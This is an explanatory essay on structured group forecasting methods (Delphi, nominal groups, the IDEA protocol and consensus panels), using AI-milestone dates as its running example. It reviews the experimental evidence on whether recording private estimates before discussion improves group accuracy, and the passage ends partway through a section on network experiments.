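# Whether sharing an initial estimate before discussion improves structured group forecasts of AI milestones

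## What does sharing an initial estimate mean in a group forecast?

A structured group forecast is a prediction that several people make together under fixed rules about who gives an estimate, who sees it and when discussion starts. Organisers use such groups when data are scarce and they have to rely on judgement, for example to forecast the world's population decades ahead, the condition of a coral reef next season or the year in which a machine will first manage some task. An AI milestone is a defined capability, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) or the length of task that a system can complete. A panel forecasts when a system will reach the milestone or the probability that one will.

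In many of these procedures, each member writes down an estimate alone before the group talks. The group then sees the estimates and discusses them, and members may revise their own. "Sharing initial estimates" is a common name for this whole sequence, though its four steps can also occur separately.

Forming an initial estimate means recording a number, date, probability or interval before any contact with the group. Members therefore have to think before hearing anyone else, and the organiser gets independent judgements to average, even if nobody in the group sees them. Revealing means showing the estimates to other members, with or without names, all at once or in turn, as a full list or as a summary. Discussing means exchanging reasons and evidence, in speech or in writing, and often settling what the question means. Revising means giving a second estimate, either privately or in front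 of everyone.

Some panels do not use all four steps. In a numeric exchange, for instance, members see one another's figures and revise their own, but give no reasons. If a panel that uses all four steps forecasts well, we cannot tell from that result alone which step was responsible.

### One question under five procedures

Suppose five specialists face the question "In what year will an AI system first pass test X?" and suppose that, alone at their desks, they would answer 2028, 2029, 2030, 2033 and 2045. (The figures are invented.)

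In an unstructured meeting, nobody writes anything down. The most senior of the five speaks first and says 2045. The one who had 2028 in mind decides that this sounds rash and says "early thirties, perhaps". The chair reports the group's view as 2038. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), a report for the RAND Corporation, lists what tends to go wrong in such meetings. The person who talks most sways the result, though talking a lot has little to do with knowing a lot. Much of the talk serves the interests of members or the group instead of addressing the problem, and people shift towards the majority view.

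Under Delphi, the five specialists never meet. A facilitator sends them questionnaires and returns anonymous feedback on the group's answers. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) follows one numerical question, the world's population in 2000, through four rounds, and the question about test X would go through the same four. In round one, each specialist sends in a year and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4. The facilitator reports back the median, 2030, and the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers), here 2029 to 2033. In round two, the members reconsider their answers and write down their reasons. In the version that Olaf Helmer, one of the method's inventors, set out in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967), the facilitator invites members outside the interquartile range, here the specialists at 2028 and 2045, to defend their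 answers or re-evaluate them. In round three, members read a summary of the arguments for early and late dates and say which they find unconvincing and why. In round four, they read the counter-arguments and give a final year, which can be the same as their first. The median of the final years is the panel's answer.

In practice, Delphi exercises are often simpler than this. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, observe that organisers rarely repeat the process more than once or twice. They also note that organisers often ask each member for a single figure, such as the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, instead of asking for written justifications of extreme answers. The missing justifications matter here because without reasons a Delphi has no discussion step, and members only exchange numbers.

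The nominal group technique puts the five specialists in one room but has them start in silence, as a group in name only. The teaching exercise *Nominal Group Technique (NGT)*, which follows a 1975 handbook by Delbecq, Van de Ven and Gustafson, has members write down ideas silently, read them out in turn for the record, discuss each one, and then vote privately. The technique was developed for generating ideas and setting priorities, so a forecasting panel has to adapt it. Each specialist writes down a year and reads it out in turn, the facilitator lists the years on the board, the group discusses them, and everyone privately writes a final year for the facilitator to average. The initial estimates are not anonymous, because the specialists read them out in front of the group.

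The IDEA protocol is named after its steps: Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. In the version described by *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), specialists first look into the question and clarify its meaning (does a pass count if the system had internet access?). Each then privately gives a best estimate with a lower and an upper bound, usually by answering four set questions. The facilitator shows members how their answers compare with the others' and leads a discussion in which they cross-examine one another's evidence. They estimate again in private, and the facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically. Both rounds of estimates are anonymous in Hemming's slides, *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. According to *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang,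 Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), the discussion can run by email, by video call or in person, but video is preferable because email dampens engagement and travel is expensive. Anonymity is probably hard to maintain in a live discussion, though, because a member who argues at length that passing test X is decades away reveals roughly what he estimated.

Researchers have already used IDEA on questions about AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use it to estimate, among other things, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a given piece of malware with help from a model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a stated difficulty. They call the process a modified Delphi. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, a study of AI, national security and human enhancement with 33 recruited participants, used the protocol to score emerging issues,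 and its organisers sought agreement only on the meaning of technical terms.

A consensus panel, by contrast, must agree on one year. If the five agree on 2034, a reader of the result cannot tell that one of them began at 2045. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes between groups that combine their judgements behaviourally, through interaction among their members, and cases where an analyst combines the judgements with a formula. Each of Dalkey's consensus groups chose a discussion leader at random, listed everything relevant its members knew, estimated the answer in several ways, judged how solid each approach was and then tried to agree on a figure. The groups reached agreement on 19 of 20 questions. The procedure did not require members to record a personal estimate first, although a consensus panel can add that step. Hemming and colleagues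 point out that policies of the International Union for Conservation of Nature and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change call for consensus when groups give judgements, but offer little or no advice on how to reach it.

| Method | Form alone | Reveal | Discuss | Revise | Anonymous estimates? | Agreement required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured meeting | No | As people speak | Yes | Informally | No | No, though the chair often reports one view |
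| Delphi | Yes | Summary of the group's answers | In writing, through the facilitator | Yes, over several rounds | Yes | No |
| Nominal group technique | Yes | Aloud, in turn | Yes | Yes, in private | Only the final ones | No |
| IDEA protocol | Yes | Without names | Yes, with a facilitator | Yes, in private | Yes, both rounds | No |
| Consensus panel | Optional | Varies | Yes | Towards one shared answer | Usually not | Yes |

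The term "estimate-talk-estimate" is used for procedures in more than one of these rows. *Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (Green, Armstrong and Graefe, 2007) uses it for a "Mini-Delphi", meaning Delphi procedures inside an ordinary meeting. Other writers use it for Delphi as a whole, or for a nominal group that estimates quantities. Because the term doesn't specify whether members saw one another's numbers, whether names were attached or whether members talked aloud, readers need to check the procedure behind any result described this way.

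### Where the methods came from

Dayé (2018), in *How to train your oracle*, traces Delphi to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at RAND ran experiments on how well groups of experts predict. In the first application, which was military, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts to choose targets in an industrial economy and estimate how many atomic bombs would cut its munitions output by a set amount. The experts answered five questionnaires about a week apart, with interviews after the first and third. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the target was the United States, and the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and their last from 167 to 360. Brown puts the final ratio of highest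 to lowest at about 3 to 1, while heise online's figures give a ratio nearer 2 to 1. RAND released the study for open publication only in 1962.

The narrowing is striking, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, because nobody could check the number and seven people can converge just as smoothly on a wrong answer.

Delphi became widely known through technology forecasts. In 1964 six panels at RAND, one of them on automation, answered four questionnaires about two months apart and judged more than 200 items on the state of the world 25 to 50 years ahead. Dalkey credits the resulting report, by Gordon and Helmer, with greatly increasing interest in the method. By 1969, he guessed, well over a hundred studies were finished, under way or planned. Validation came more slowly. In *Delphi Assessment*, also written at RAND, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated,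 and wanted more rigorous questionnaire methods to replace it. Three decades later, Green and colleagues thought Delphi was greatly under-used.

André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed the nominal group technique in 1968 as a "participation technique for social planning", in the words of SSWM, an online toolbox for water and sanitation planners. It was meant to get ideas from everyone present, including the quiet ones, and numerical accuracy became a goal only when researchers began using the format for estimation.

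### Terms for judging the result

Anchoring happens when a number that someone has already seen or stated shifts their later estimate towards it. For example, a specialist who would have said 2030 might write 2034 after hearing a colleague say 2045. The specialist's own first estimate can also be an anchor, if having written 2030 makes it harder to move to 2036 when the evidence calls for it. Moving towards a colleague's estimate is not always a mistake, since the colleague may know something the specialist doesn't. It is more clearly a mistake to move towards a number that carries no information, and Hemming and colleagues count anchoring on irrelevant information among the causes of poor expert judgement.

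Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. As Hemming and colleagues define it, someone who gives 80% intervals for ten similar questions is perfectly calibrated if eight of the intervals contain the truth. If only five do, the forecaster is overconfident. An interval can also be too wide to be useful, such as one from 2027 to 2100 for test X, even though it will very likely contain the date.

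The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures the accuracy of probabilities. The year question first has to become a yes-or-no question, such as "Will an AI system pass test X by the end of 2030?" The score is then the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the system passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% always scores 0.25. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles these figures, so scores from different studies need a check before anyone compares them.)

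### Why the plain average is the right opponent

The averaging benchmark is the mean or median of the initial estimates with no interaction at all. It costs one round of questions and some arithmetic, and it is harder to beat than it looks. Dalkey called it a near-tautology that one does at least as well to take the mean or median as to pick one of several equally qualified experts at random. For the mean, the reason is a simple inequality. If *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the estimates, *x̄* is their mean and *T* is the truth, then

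|*x̄* − *T*| ≤ (1/*n*) Σ |*xᵢ* − *T*|

The error of the mean forecast is no larger than the members' average error, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose a system passes test X in 2031. The five specialists are off by 3, 2, 1, 2 and 14 years, or 4.4 on average. The mean of their forecasts, 2033, is off by two years, and the median, 2030, is off by one.

The unstructured meeting's forecast was 2038, which missed by seven years. Suppose a Delphi panel of the same five people ends with a median of 2033, a miss of two. A study comparing the two would report a gain of five years and recommend Delphi. Yet the median of the first questionnaire, before any feedback went out, missed by only one year. The gain came from asking people separately and taking the median, and the later rounds made the forecast slightly worse. This case is invented but plausible. *Group Confidence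 Pressures in Iterative Decisions* reports an experiment in which pooled individual estimates were somewhat more accurate than those of either kind of interacting group, while group members grew more confident.

Discussion can help most when all the forecasters err in the same direction, because averaging can't cancel those errors. If a system first passes test X in 2050, all five specialists were too early, and their mean estimate is off by 17 years, as much as their individual estimates are on average. One of them may have known that the test's organisers were about to tighten the rules. Averaging gives that knowledge one-fifth of the weight, whereas ten minutes of discussion could share it with everyone. But discussion spreads errors just as readily, and Green and colleagues warn that a misinformed panel gains only confidence from Delphi.

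Besides starting the discussion, private initial estimates can show whether it helped. An organiser who keeps them can compare their accuracy with that of the revised estimates once the outcome is known. This isn't possible after an unstructured meeting, because nobody recorded their initial estimates.

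## Do groups do better when members write down estimates before talking?

Few experiments have isolated the effect of writing down estimates before a discussion. Doing so requires giving two sets of groups the same questions, the same discussion and the same way of settling on an answer, and having only one set write down estimates before anybody speaks. Most experiments have instead compared complete methods, such as a Delphi panel and an ordinary meeting, which differ in several steps. Keeping private estimates still gives an organiser a baseline for judging the discussion, whether or not writing them down improves the forecast.

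### Pairs that write first and pairs that only talk

The most direct evidence comes from pairs of people ("dyads"). In *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2018) compared pairs' joint estimates of quantities with the average of the partners' independent estimates. They examined whether the result depended on partners estimating independently before they talked, and on whether the question allowed a wide range of answers or had natural limits. A later German experiment on pairs included both types of question. It asked for the population of Hamburg, where a guess can be too high by a factor of ten, and the percentage of households with a pet, where a sensible answer can't exceed 100.

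On questions with a wide range, discussion beat averaging because partners prevented or caught very large errors. On bounded questions, pairs who estimated first and then talked did about as well as the average of their two estimates. Talking without estimating first greatly reduced accuracy on both types of question. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* attributes this to the narrower range of values these pairs considered.

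An invented example shows how both effects could arise. Hamburg has about 1.9 million inhabitants. Suppose that one partner writes 1.2 million and the other 15 million. Their average, 8.1 million, is more than four times the true figure. When they compare estimates, one of them points out that Berlin, Germany's largest city, has fewer than four million people, so they drop the 15 million and settle near the correct figure. With the pet question, the two might write 30% and 60%. Neither figure is absurd, so they have no wild error to correct through discussion and will probably end up near the average anyway.

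Suppose another pair starts talking straight away. One partner tentatively suggests about 600,000. The other, who would have written 2.5 million if left alone, starts thinking about figures close to 600,000, and they agree on 700,000. The average of what they would have written is 1.55 million, which is much closer to the true figure. Neither partner bullied the other, and neither will notice the loss because nobody mentioned 2.5 million.

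The paper therefore advises people to form independent judgements first, so that they have a wide range of answers, and then use discussion to remove the extremely large errors. Discussion itself can improve accuracy. In four earlier studies of pairs, *Two to tango* (Minson, Liberman and Ross) found that partners gained more accuracy when they had to reach a joint estimate by talking than when they exchanged numerical bids until they agreed.

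The date of an AI milestone resembles the answer to the Hamburg question because neither has an upper limit, while a probability or a percentage score on a benchmark resembles the answer to the pet question. If the results for pairs hold for panels, discussion after private estimates helps more with dates than with probabilities, but skipping the private estimates makes both less accurate.

### Does a pair that only talks hold two opinions?

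The 2018 experiments followed a dispute about how much a pair's judgement is worth. In 2012 Minson and Mueller had individuals and pairs estimate percentages, see another individual's or pair's estimate, and then revise their own. Pairs were more confident in their estimates than individuals were, and moved less towards the outside estimate. The pairs' revised estimates would have been significantly more accurate if they had given outside input as much weight as individuals gave it, according to the abstract reproduced in *When two heads are worse than one* (Bownds, 2012). Minson and Mueller concluded that working together makes people too resistant to advice.

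Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt objected in 2013 that pairs *ought* to give advice less weight than individuals do, and they restate the argument in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do* (2019). They argue that when one person receives advice from someone equally competent, there are two opinions, so the advice deserves half the weight. When a pair receives the same advice, there are three opinions, so it deserves only a third. A pair should therefore give advice two-thirds of the weight that an individual gives it. The pairs in Minson and Mueller's own data did roughly that, so on this reading they were no more stubborn than the individuals.

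Minson had described pairs similarly in a comment posted in May 2011 on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* (2011). She wrote that pairs are more accurate partly because they draw on two estimates instead of one.

Minson and Mueller (2013) took the opposite view in their reply to the German researchers. They pointed out that a pair counts as two opinions only if those opinions are independent. In their experiment they were not, because partners began talking without first committing to individual estimates, which Minson and Mueller call common practice in many real settings. The pairs' first joint estimates were off by 40.4 percentage points on average, compared with 34.4 for the averaged estimates of two individuals who had never spoken, a statistically significant difference (p < .03).

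They also calculated how much weight each side should have given the other's estimate to reach the correct answer. If a pair's estimate were worth two individual estimates, an individual who received it should have given it 66.7% of the weight. The best weight was 47.1%, which was not significantly different from half, so a pair's estimate was worth about as much as one person's.

Schultze and colleagues later accepted that the assumption of independence had failed in the original experiment, and thought this was probably because nobody had made an individual estimate before the discussion. They noted that most earlier research on group judgement had required such estimates. Both sides now agree that the organiser of a forecasting panel cannot assume that two people who go straight into discussion will provide two independent opinions.

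Pairs that talk before estimating still seem to treat their opinions as independent. Schultze and colleagues repeated the experiment with 299 students and 15 questions, and again had the pairs talk without estimating first. They measured the weight of advice as the share of the distance that people moved towards it, so a pair that starts at 40%, hears 60% and revises to 45% has given the advice a weight of 0.25. Individuals gave advice an average weight of 0.36. Pairs that treated their opinions as independent would give it two-thirds of that weight, or 0.24, and the pairs' average was 0.23. They discounted advice to a similar degree even on questions where almost everyone errs in the same direction, so that a second person adds very little. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people believe two heads are better than one but fail to notice how much they have influenced each other. A panel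 that talks before its members write down estimates may therefore lose independent opinions and still treat outside evidence as if it had them.

The replication also gives a rough idea of how much accuracy the original pairs lost. Averaging two estimates cancels errors only when the estimates lie on opposite sides of the truth. Schultze and colleagues paired individuals' answers at random and found them on opposite sides in just 9% of cases on the percentage questions from the original experiment. If the original participants were similar, averaging two people's estimates reduced the average error by at most 4.5 points (at most 50 points in 9% of cases). The averaged estimates had an average error of 34.4 points, so one person's would be no more than about 39. The pairs who only talked had an average error of 40.4, slightly worse than this estimate for a person working alone. The original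 comparison of pairs with individuals found no significant difference in accuracy, so it is safer to conclude that the second person didn't improve accuracy.

The 2013 comparison by itself doesn't isolate the effect of writing an estimate first. Its pairs talked without writing estimates first, and its individuals wrote estimates without talking, so discussion alone could have caused the whole six-point gap. The 2018 design addresses this by including pairs who did both. On bounded questions, those pairs matched the average of their estimates, which suggests that the 2013 gap came from skipping the written estimates rather than from talking.

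### Comparisons of whole methods

Older experiments compared complete procedures. In an influential 1973 experiment, Gustafson, Shukla, Delbecq and Walster compared separate individuals, ordinary interacting groups, Delphi groups and nominal groups, whose procedure they called estimate-talk-estimate. Participants judged how likely it was that a person of a given height or weight was male. The nominal groups were more accurate than either the interacting groups or the Delphi groups, according to the summary in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010). (Delbecq co-invented the nominal group technique.) The Delphi groups did no better than separate individuals, and their second estimates, made after feedback, were sometimes worse than their first.

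Both the nominal and the interacting groups talked, but only the nominal groups are sure to have written estimates first. Comparing them isolates the effect of the first estimate only if members of the interacting groups also gave private figures after the discussion. If the interacting groups instead had to agree on one figure, the nominal groups' success could also be due to revising their estimates privately or averaging them.

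David Boje and Keith Murnighan made the comparison a few years later. In their experiment, reported in *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions* (1982), pooled individual estimates did somewhat better than interacting groups. Their 1978 working paper, *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, gives the details. They had 324 undergraduates, in groups of three, seven or eleven, answer four questions three times each. Two questions came from Gustafson's experiment. One was this: if the average man weighs 154 pounds and the average woman 128, how many of 100 people who weigh 150 pounds are men? (The answer is about 81.) The other two, on the diameter of Jupiter and the number of dollar bills in a pound, came from an almanac or involved similar facts.

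Members of the nominal and Delphi groups gave a reason with each estimate. The nominal groups briefly discussed theirs aloud, while members of the Delphi groups sat behind partitions and received copies of one another's estimates and reasons. In the third condition, people thought again on their own, and the experimenters put their answers together into artificial groups. The nominal groups had significantly larger absolute errors than the other two, and group size made no difference.

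All three conditions began with a private estimate, so this experiment cannot show whether writing first helps, only how estimates changed afterward. The average estimate of Jupiter's diameter, which is 86,800 miles, moved further from the truth in all three conditions, and it moved more in the groups that exchanged estimates and reasons. Over the three rounds, it rose from 154,000 miles to 198,600 in the nominal groups and from 95,990 to 173,100 in the Delphi groups. Among people who reconsidered alone, it rose from 119,600 to 136,600.

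However, the nominal groups were already far off before anyone had spoken. Their first answers on Jupiter were much worse than those of the Delphi groups, and across all four questions their first answers varied about four times as much. Some of the technique's poor result must therefore come from the luck of who ended up in which group. A reader who saw only the final answers would have wrongly blamed the method for that part.

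Later comparisons of the two techniques have the same limitation. Rowe and Wright's review in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* lists two studies in which nominal groups did better than Delphi groups, three with no notable difference and one in which Delphi did better. Members of both kinds of group first estimate alone, so these studies compare spoken discussion with written feedback. The review's strongest result is that Delphi groups did better than simple pooling of individual judgements in twelve studies, worse in two and equally well in two. That comparison does not isolate the effect of private estimates either, because both methods use them and Delphi adds feedback and revision.

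The comparisons with ordinary meetings are more relevant but fewer. Rowe and Wright count five studies in favour of Delphi, one against and one tie. Graefe and Armstrong started from an earlier review by Rowe and Wright and removed two papers that had not measured accuracy on quantitative questions, which left three studies in favour, one against and two ties.

Two experiments on probabilities found that the choice of method hardly mattered. Fischer's *When oracles fail* (1981) compares four ways to combine probability forecasts: plain averaging, discussion until the group agrees, Delphi, and Gustafson's estimate-talk-estimate. Combining several people's opinions was substantially better than relying on one expert, but Fischer found no evidence that which method was used made a substantial difference.

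Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, had ten groups of four, mostly graduate students, answer 20 two-choice questions and 20 questions about percentages under each of five procedures: no interaction, Delphi, the nominal group technique, a mixture of those two, and discussion to consensus. For the two-choice questions, Seaver used a quadratic score equal to one minus the original Brier score, so higher is better. The experiment mainly tested whether interaction adds anything to separate judgements, and a simple equal-weight average without interaction generally scored as well as the probabilities groups gave after interacting. Interaction pushed the probabilities closer to 0 or 1 and made them less well calibrated, but the kind of interaction had little effect.

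### The largest comparison with ordinary meetings

Graefe and Armstrong's experiment seems to be the strongest evidence against writing estimates first. They randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, mostly of four to six people, with 11 groups for each of four methods. The methods were ordinary meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets, in which members buy and sell contracts that pay out according to the correct answer, and the price serves as the group's estimate. Each group answered ten factual questions in percentages. Before the experiment, eight outside experts predicted how the methods would rank, and none expected ordinary meetings to beat any of the other three.

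| Method | Private estimates first? | Contact between members | Group's final figure | Mean absolute error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Yes | Anonymous figures and written comments | Median of second estimates | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | Yes | Discussion around a table | Median of final private estimates | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | In 6 of the 11 groups | Trading only, without reasons | Last market price | 7.07 |
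| Ordinary meeting | No | Discussion around a table | Figure the group agreed on | 7.21 |

Ordinary meetings came last, as the researchers had expected, but the differences among the four methods were not statistically significant. Nominal groups beat meetings on one question, lost to them on another and did not differ significantly from them on the other eight. All three structured methods did better than members' initial individual estimates, but only Delphi did significantly better than the plain average of those estimates.

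As the table shows, nominal groups differed from meetings in more than the first estimates. Members also revised in private, and the researchers took the median instead of asking for agreement. Even if nominal groups had clearly done better, we could not have attributed the difference to the first estimates.

The prediction markets come closer to a direct test, because members of six groups wrote down estimates before trading and members of the other five started trading immediately. But the comparison is very small, with only eleven groups. Traders also can't explain their reasoning to each other, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about the effect of writing down estimates before a discussion.

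### How much should the null results count?

The size of the differences suggests that Graefe and Armstrong's result is compatible with the finding that skipping independent estimates greatly harms accuracy on any kind of question. Their meetings had an average error about 22% larger than that of the nominal groups. In Minson and Mueller's 2013 analysis, pairs who only talked had an average error about 17% larger than that of two independent people. The comparisons are not identical, and other steps may account for part of the 22%, but the differences are similar in size. The 22% difference was not statistically significant, but with only 11 groups per method, that is weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

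The questions may also have made private estimates less useful than usual. All of them were bounded, and the 2018 result for pairs suggests that on bounded questions, discussion after independent estimates will only match the average, which is roughly what the nominal groups did. Each question also included a reference figure to give the markets a starting price. For example, one gave the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 1900, 4.1%, and asked for the share in 2000. Everyone, including people working alone, therefore started from the same number, so writing estimates first may have done less to widen the range of answers.

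The 2018 finding may also be a poor guide to panels, because it comes from pairs. In a pair, the only person who could contradict the first number spoken has already heard it. In a group of five or six, someone is more likely to have a very different figure in mind and to mention it, so skipping the initial estimate could do less harm. But a single opening number can also influence five listeners at once. The experiments on pairs can't show which effect is stronger, and none of the experiments on larger groups varies only whether members make an estimate before discussion.

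The evidence still favours writing first. In the one design that separates this step from the others, groups did much worse when they skipped it. A second data set also supports writing first, and the null results come mostly from experiments where every group wrote first or too few groups took part. Writing first takes a few minutes, and its main possible drawback is that people may cling to the number they wrote. The older experiments do cast doubt on the value of the steps that follow, since Boje and Murnighan's groups and Seaver's gained little or nothing over plain averages by interacting.

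Conditions in Graefe and Armstrong's meetings were also unusually favorable, because the students had no bosses in the room and the questions did not require specialist knowledge that only one member held. Graefe and Armstrong expected ordinary meetings to do worse where there is a hierarchy or where experts know different things. Both conditions are common on expert panels. If the first person to speak is also the most senior, private estimates written beforehand may be the only record of what the others thought.

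## Does seeing other members' first estimates move a group towards the truth?

When people see one another's estimates, their own estimates usually move closer together and, on average, become more accurate. The group's forecast may not improve, though, because a panel normally publishes the mean or median of its members' estimates, and the mean can stay the same while everyone moves towards it. Whether the group's forecast moves towards the truth depends on which members revise their estimates and on where the first estimates lay.

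### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose five specialists forecast that an AI system will first pass test X in 2027, 2028, 2030, 2036 and 2049, and a system first passes in 2029. The mean of their estimates is 2034, five years too late.

A simple identity connects the error of the mean to the members' own errors and the spread of their estimates. With the same symbols as before,

(*x̄* − *T*)² = (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *T*)² − (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²

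The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their estimates. The specialists are off by 2, 1, 1, 7 and 20 years, and the squares of those errors average 91. Subtracting the variance of 66 leaves 25, the square of the mean's five-year error.

Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) point out in *The Crowd Classification Problem* that, under the identity, less variance means more error only if the individual errors stay the same, and they often change when members see one another's numbers. Suppose each specialist sees the mean and moves halfway towards it. The estimates become 2030.5, 2031, 2032, 2035 and 2041.5. The variance drops from 66 to 16.5, and the average squared error drops by the same amount, from 91 to 41.5. The members are closer together and more accurate on average, but the mean is still 2034, five years late.

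The mean improves only if individual error falls by more than the variance does. Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, use the same identity to argue that a loss of diversity is good for a group, because they judge the group by how close its members are to the truth. That measure makes sense if each member will act on their own estimate, but it matters less to someone who commissions a panel and reads only the combined figure.

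The median can behave differently from the mean. In the example, it moves from 2030 to 2032 when everyone goes halfway, so its error grows from one year to three. An organiser who planned to publish the median would have had a more accurate forecast by stopping after the first round.

The identity also holds for probabilities, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. The Brier score of the average forecast equals the members' average Brier score minus the variance of their forecasts. If three members give 20%, 50% and 80% and the event happens, their scores average 0.31, the variance is 0.06, and the average forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

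### The DeGroot model and φ

In 1974 Morris DeGroot described a simple model of how people revise their opinions. Each member starts with an estimate, sees the estimates of some or all of the others, and replaces their own with a weighted average of everything they have seen, their own figure included:

*xᵢ*(new) = Σ *wᵢⱼ* *xⱼ*(old), where each member's weights *wᵢⱼ* add up to 1

A member who ignores a colleague gives that colleague a weight of zero. The members then revise again using the new estimates. DeGroot showed that, under broad conditions, repeating this brings the group to a single figure, a weighted average of the *first* estimates. If everyone has equal influence, that figure is the plain mean, here 2034. If one member has more influence than the rest, the group ends up closer to that member's first estimate.

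Members can gain influence by refusing to change their estimates, as well as by persuading others to move towards them. When four people revise and the fifth does not, the fifth person's estimate counts for more in the new average, even if nobody found it especially convincing.

If one specialist's first estimate has a weight of 0.4 and the other four share the remaining 0.6 equally, the mean depends on which specialist has the larger weight.

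| Member with weight 0.4 | Group's new mean | Error in years (5 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2032.25 | 3.25 |
| 2028 | 2032.5 | 3.5 |
| 2030 | 2033 | 4 |
| 2036 | 2034.5 | 5.5 |
| 2049 | 2037.75 | 8.75 |

The truth lies below 2034, so the mean improves if the influential member is one of the three whose estimates are also below 2034. The share of members on the same side of the mean as the truth is φ, here 3/5. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020), a working paper last updated in March 2021, derives φ as a rule of thumb for discussions. If one person dominates and is no more likely to be right than anyone else, φ is the probability that the group moves in the right direction.

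A group that moves in the right direction can overshoot and end up less accurate. If a system passed test X in 2033, the first mean would be one year late. Giving the 2028 estimate a weight of 0.4 would halve that error, but a panel that adopted 2028 outright would be five years early. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát assume that overshooting is rare, since groups in experiments make fairly small revisions even when one member is in a very central position.

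The table also shows that φ predicts how often a dominated group improves, but not how much it gains or loses. A randomly chosen dominant member improves the forecast three times out of five, but the two losses together are as large as the three gains. The five errors in the last column therefore average five years, the same as the error of the mean before anyone had special influence. An organiser also cannot calculate φ in time to use it, because that requires the true answer.

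The median of the first estimates, 2030, is off by only one year, which is closer than any row of the table. This is because one very late estimate makes the mean later, while the median hardly depends on how late that estimate is. The median isn't always more accurate. If a system had passed in 2036, the median would have been six years early and the mean only two.

### The Zurich experiment

The best-known evidence against revealing estimates comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 ETH Zurich students in groups of 12, with each student in a separate cubicle. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy and the number of murders in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between rounds, they saw none of the others' estimates on two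 questions, the group's mean on another two, and everyone's estimates from all earlier rounds on the last two. Students earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, so nobody gained by agreeing with the others.

When students could see others' estimates, the spread within groups shrank sharply, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. To measure this, Lorenz and colleagues counted the estimates at or below the truth and those at or above it, and used the smaller count as the score. With 12 estimates, a score of 6 means that the truth lies in the middle, and 0 means that it lies outside all of them. Seeing others' estimates lowered the score by about one point. It also made the students more confident, although the group had not become more accurate.

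The collective error declined slightly when students saw others' estimates, so the experiment found less harm than the word "undermine" in the title suggests. Because the variance fell sharply while the collective error stayed roughly constant, the identity implies that the individual estimates improved. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, a doctoral dissertation (Becker, 2018), cites a reanalysis by Farrell that confirmed this. The risk was to outsiders, who could mistake the narrower range of estimates for a sign of accuracy.

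The choice of average complicates the result further. Most students guessed too low, while a few guessed far too high. When they estimated Switzerland's population density, the correct answer was 184 inhabitants per square kilometre. The mean of all the first estimates was 2,644, the median was 130 and the geometric mean was 132. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and then converts back, so that a few huge guesses don't dominate. But in the rounds where students saw a single summary figure, it was the ordinary mean, which was often far too high and pulled low guesses upwards, towards the truth. They acknowledge that this may explain the slight improvement and that other questions could produce a different result.

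Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) simulated this in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*. Schweitzer was also one of the Zurich experimenters. The simulated members were drawn partly towards the group's arithmetic mean and partly back towards their own first estimates. When estimates were skewed, this raised the group's geometric mean. The group could improve if its geometric mean had started below the truth, and got worse if it had started above. They conclude that social influence can't be called good or bad for groups in general, because its effect depends on how accurate and how diverse the group was at the start.

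Lorenz and colleagues also noticed that first estimates seemed to vary more when students knew that nobody would see them. They suggest that people who expect others to see their answers may choose safer ones to avoid standing out. The difference came mainly from the crime questions, but it appeared even though the students' figures had no names attached. If this explanation is right, an organiser who announces in advance that everyone will see the estimates may make them less independent before revealing any.

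### Equal and unequal networks

*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) mainly examines whether the pattern of contact between members matters. According to the version in Becker's dissertation, 1,360 people recruited online estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the share of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. Most worked in networks of 40. Everyone in the decentralised networks had the same number of contacts, while one member of each centralised network had far more than anyone else. The other 320 people, in eight control groups, revised their answers without seeing anyone's estimates. Everyone gave three estimates per question, and those in networks saw the average of their contacts' latest estimates before giving the second and third.

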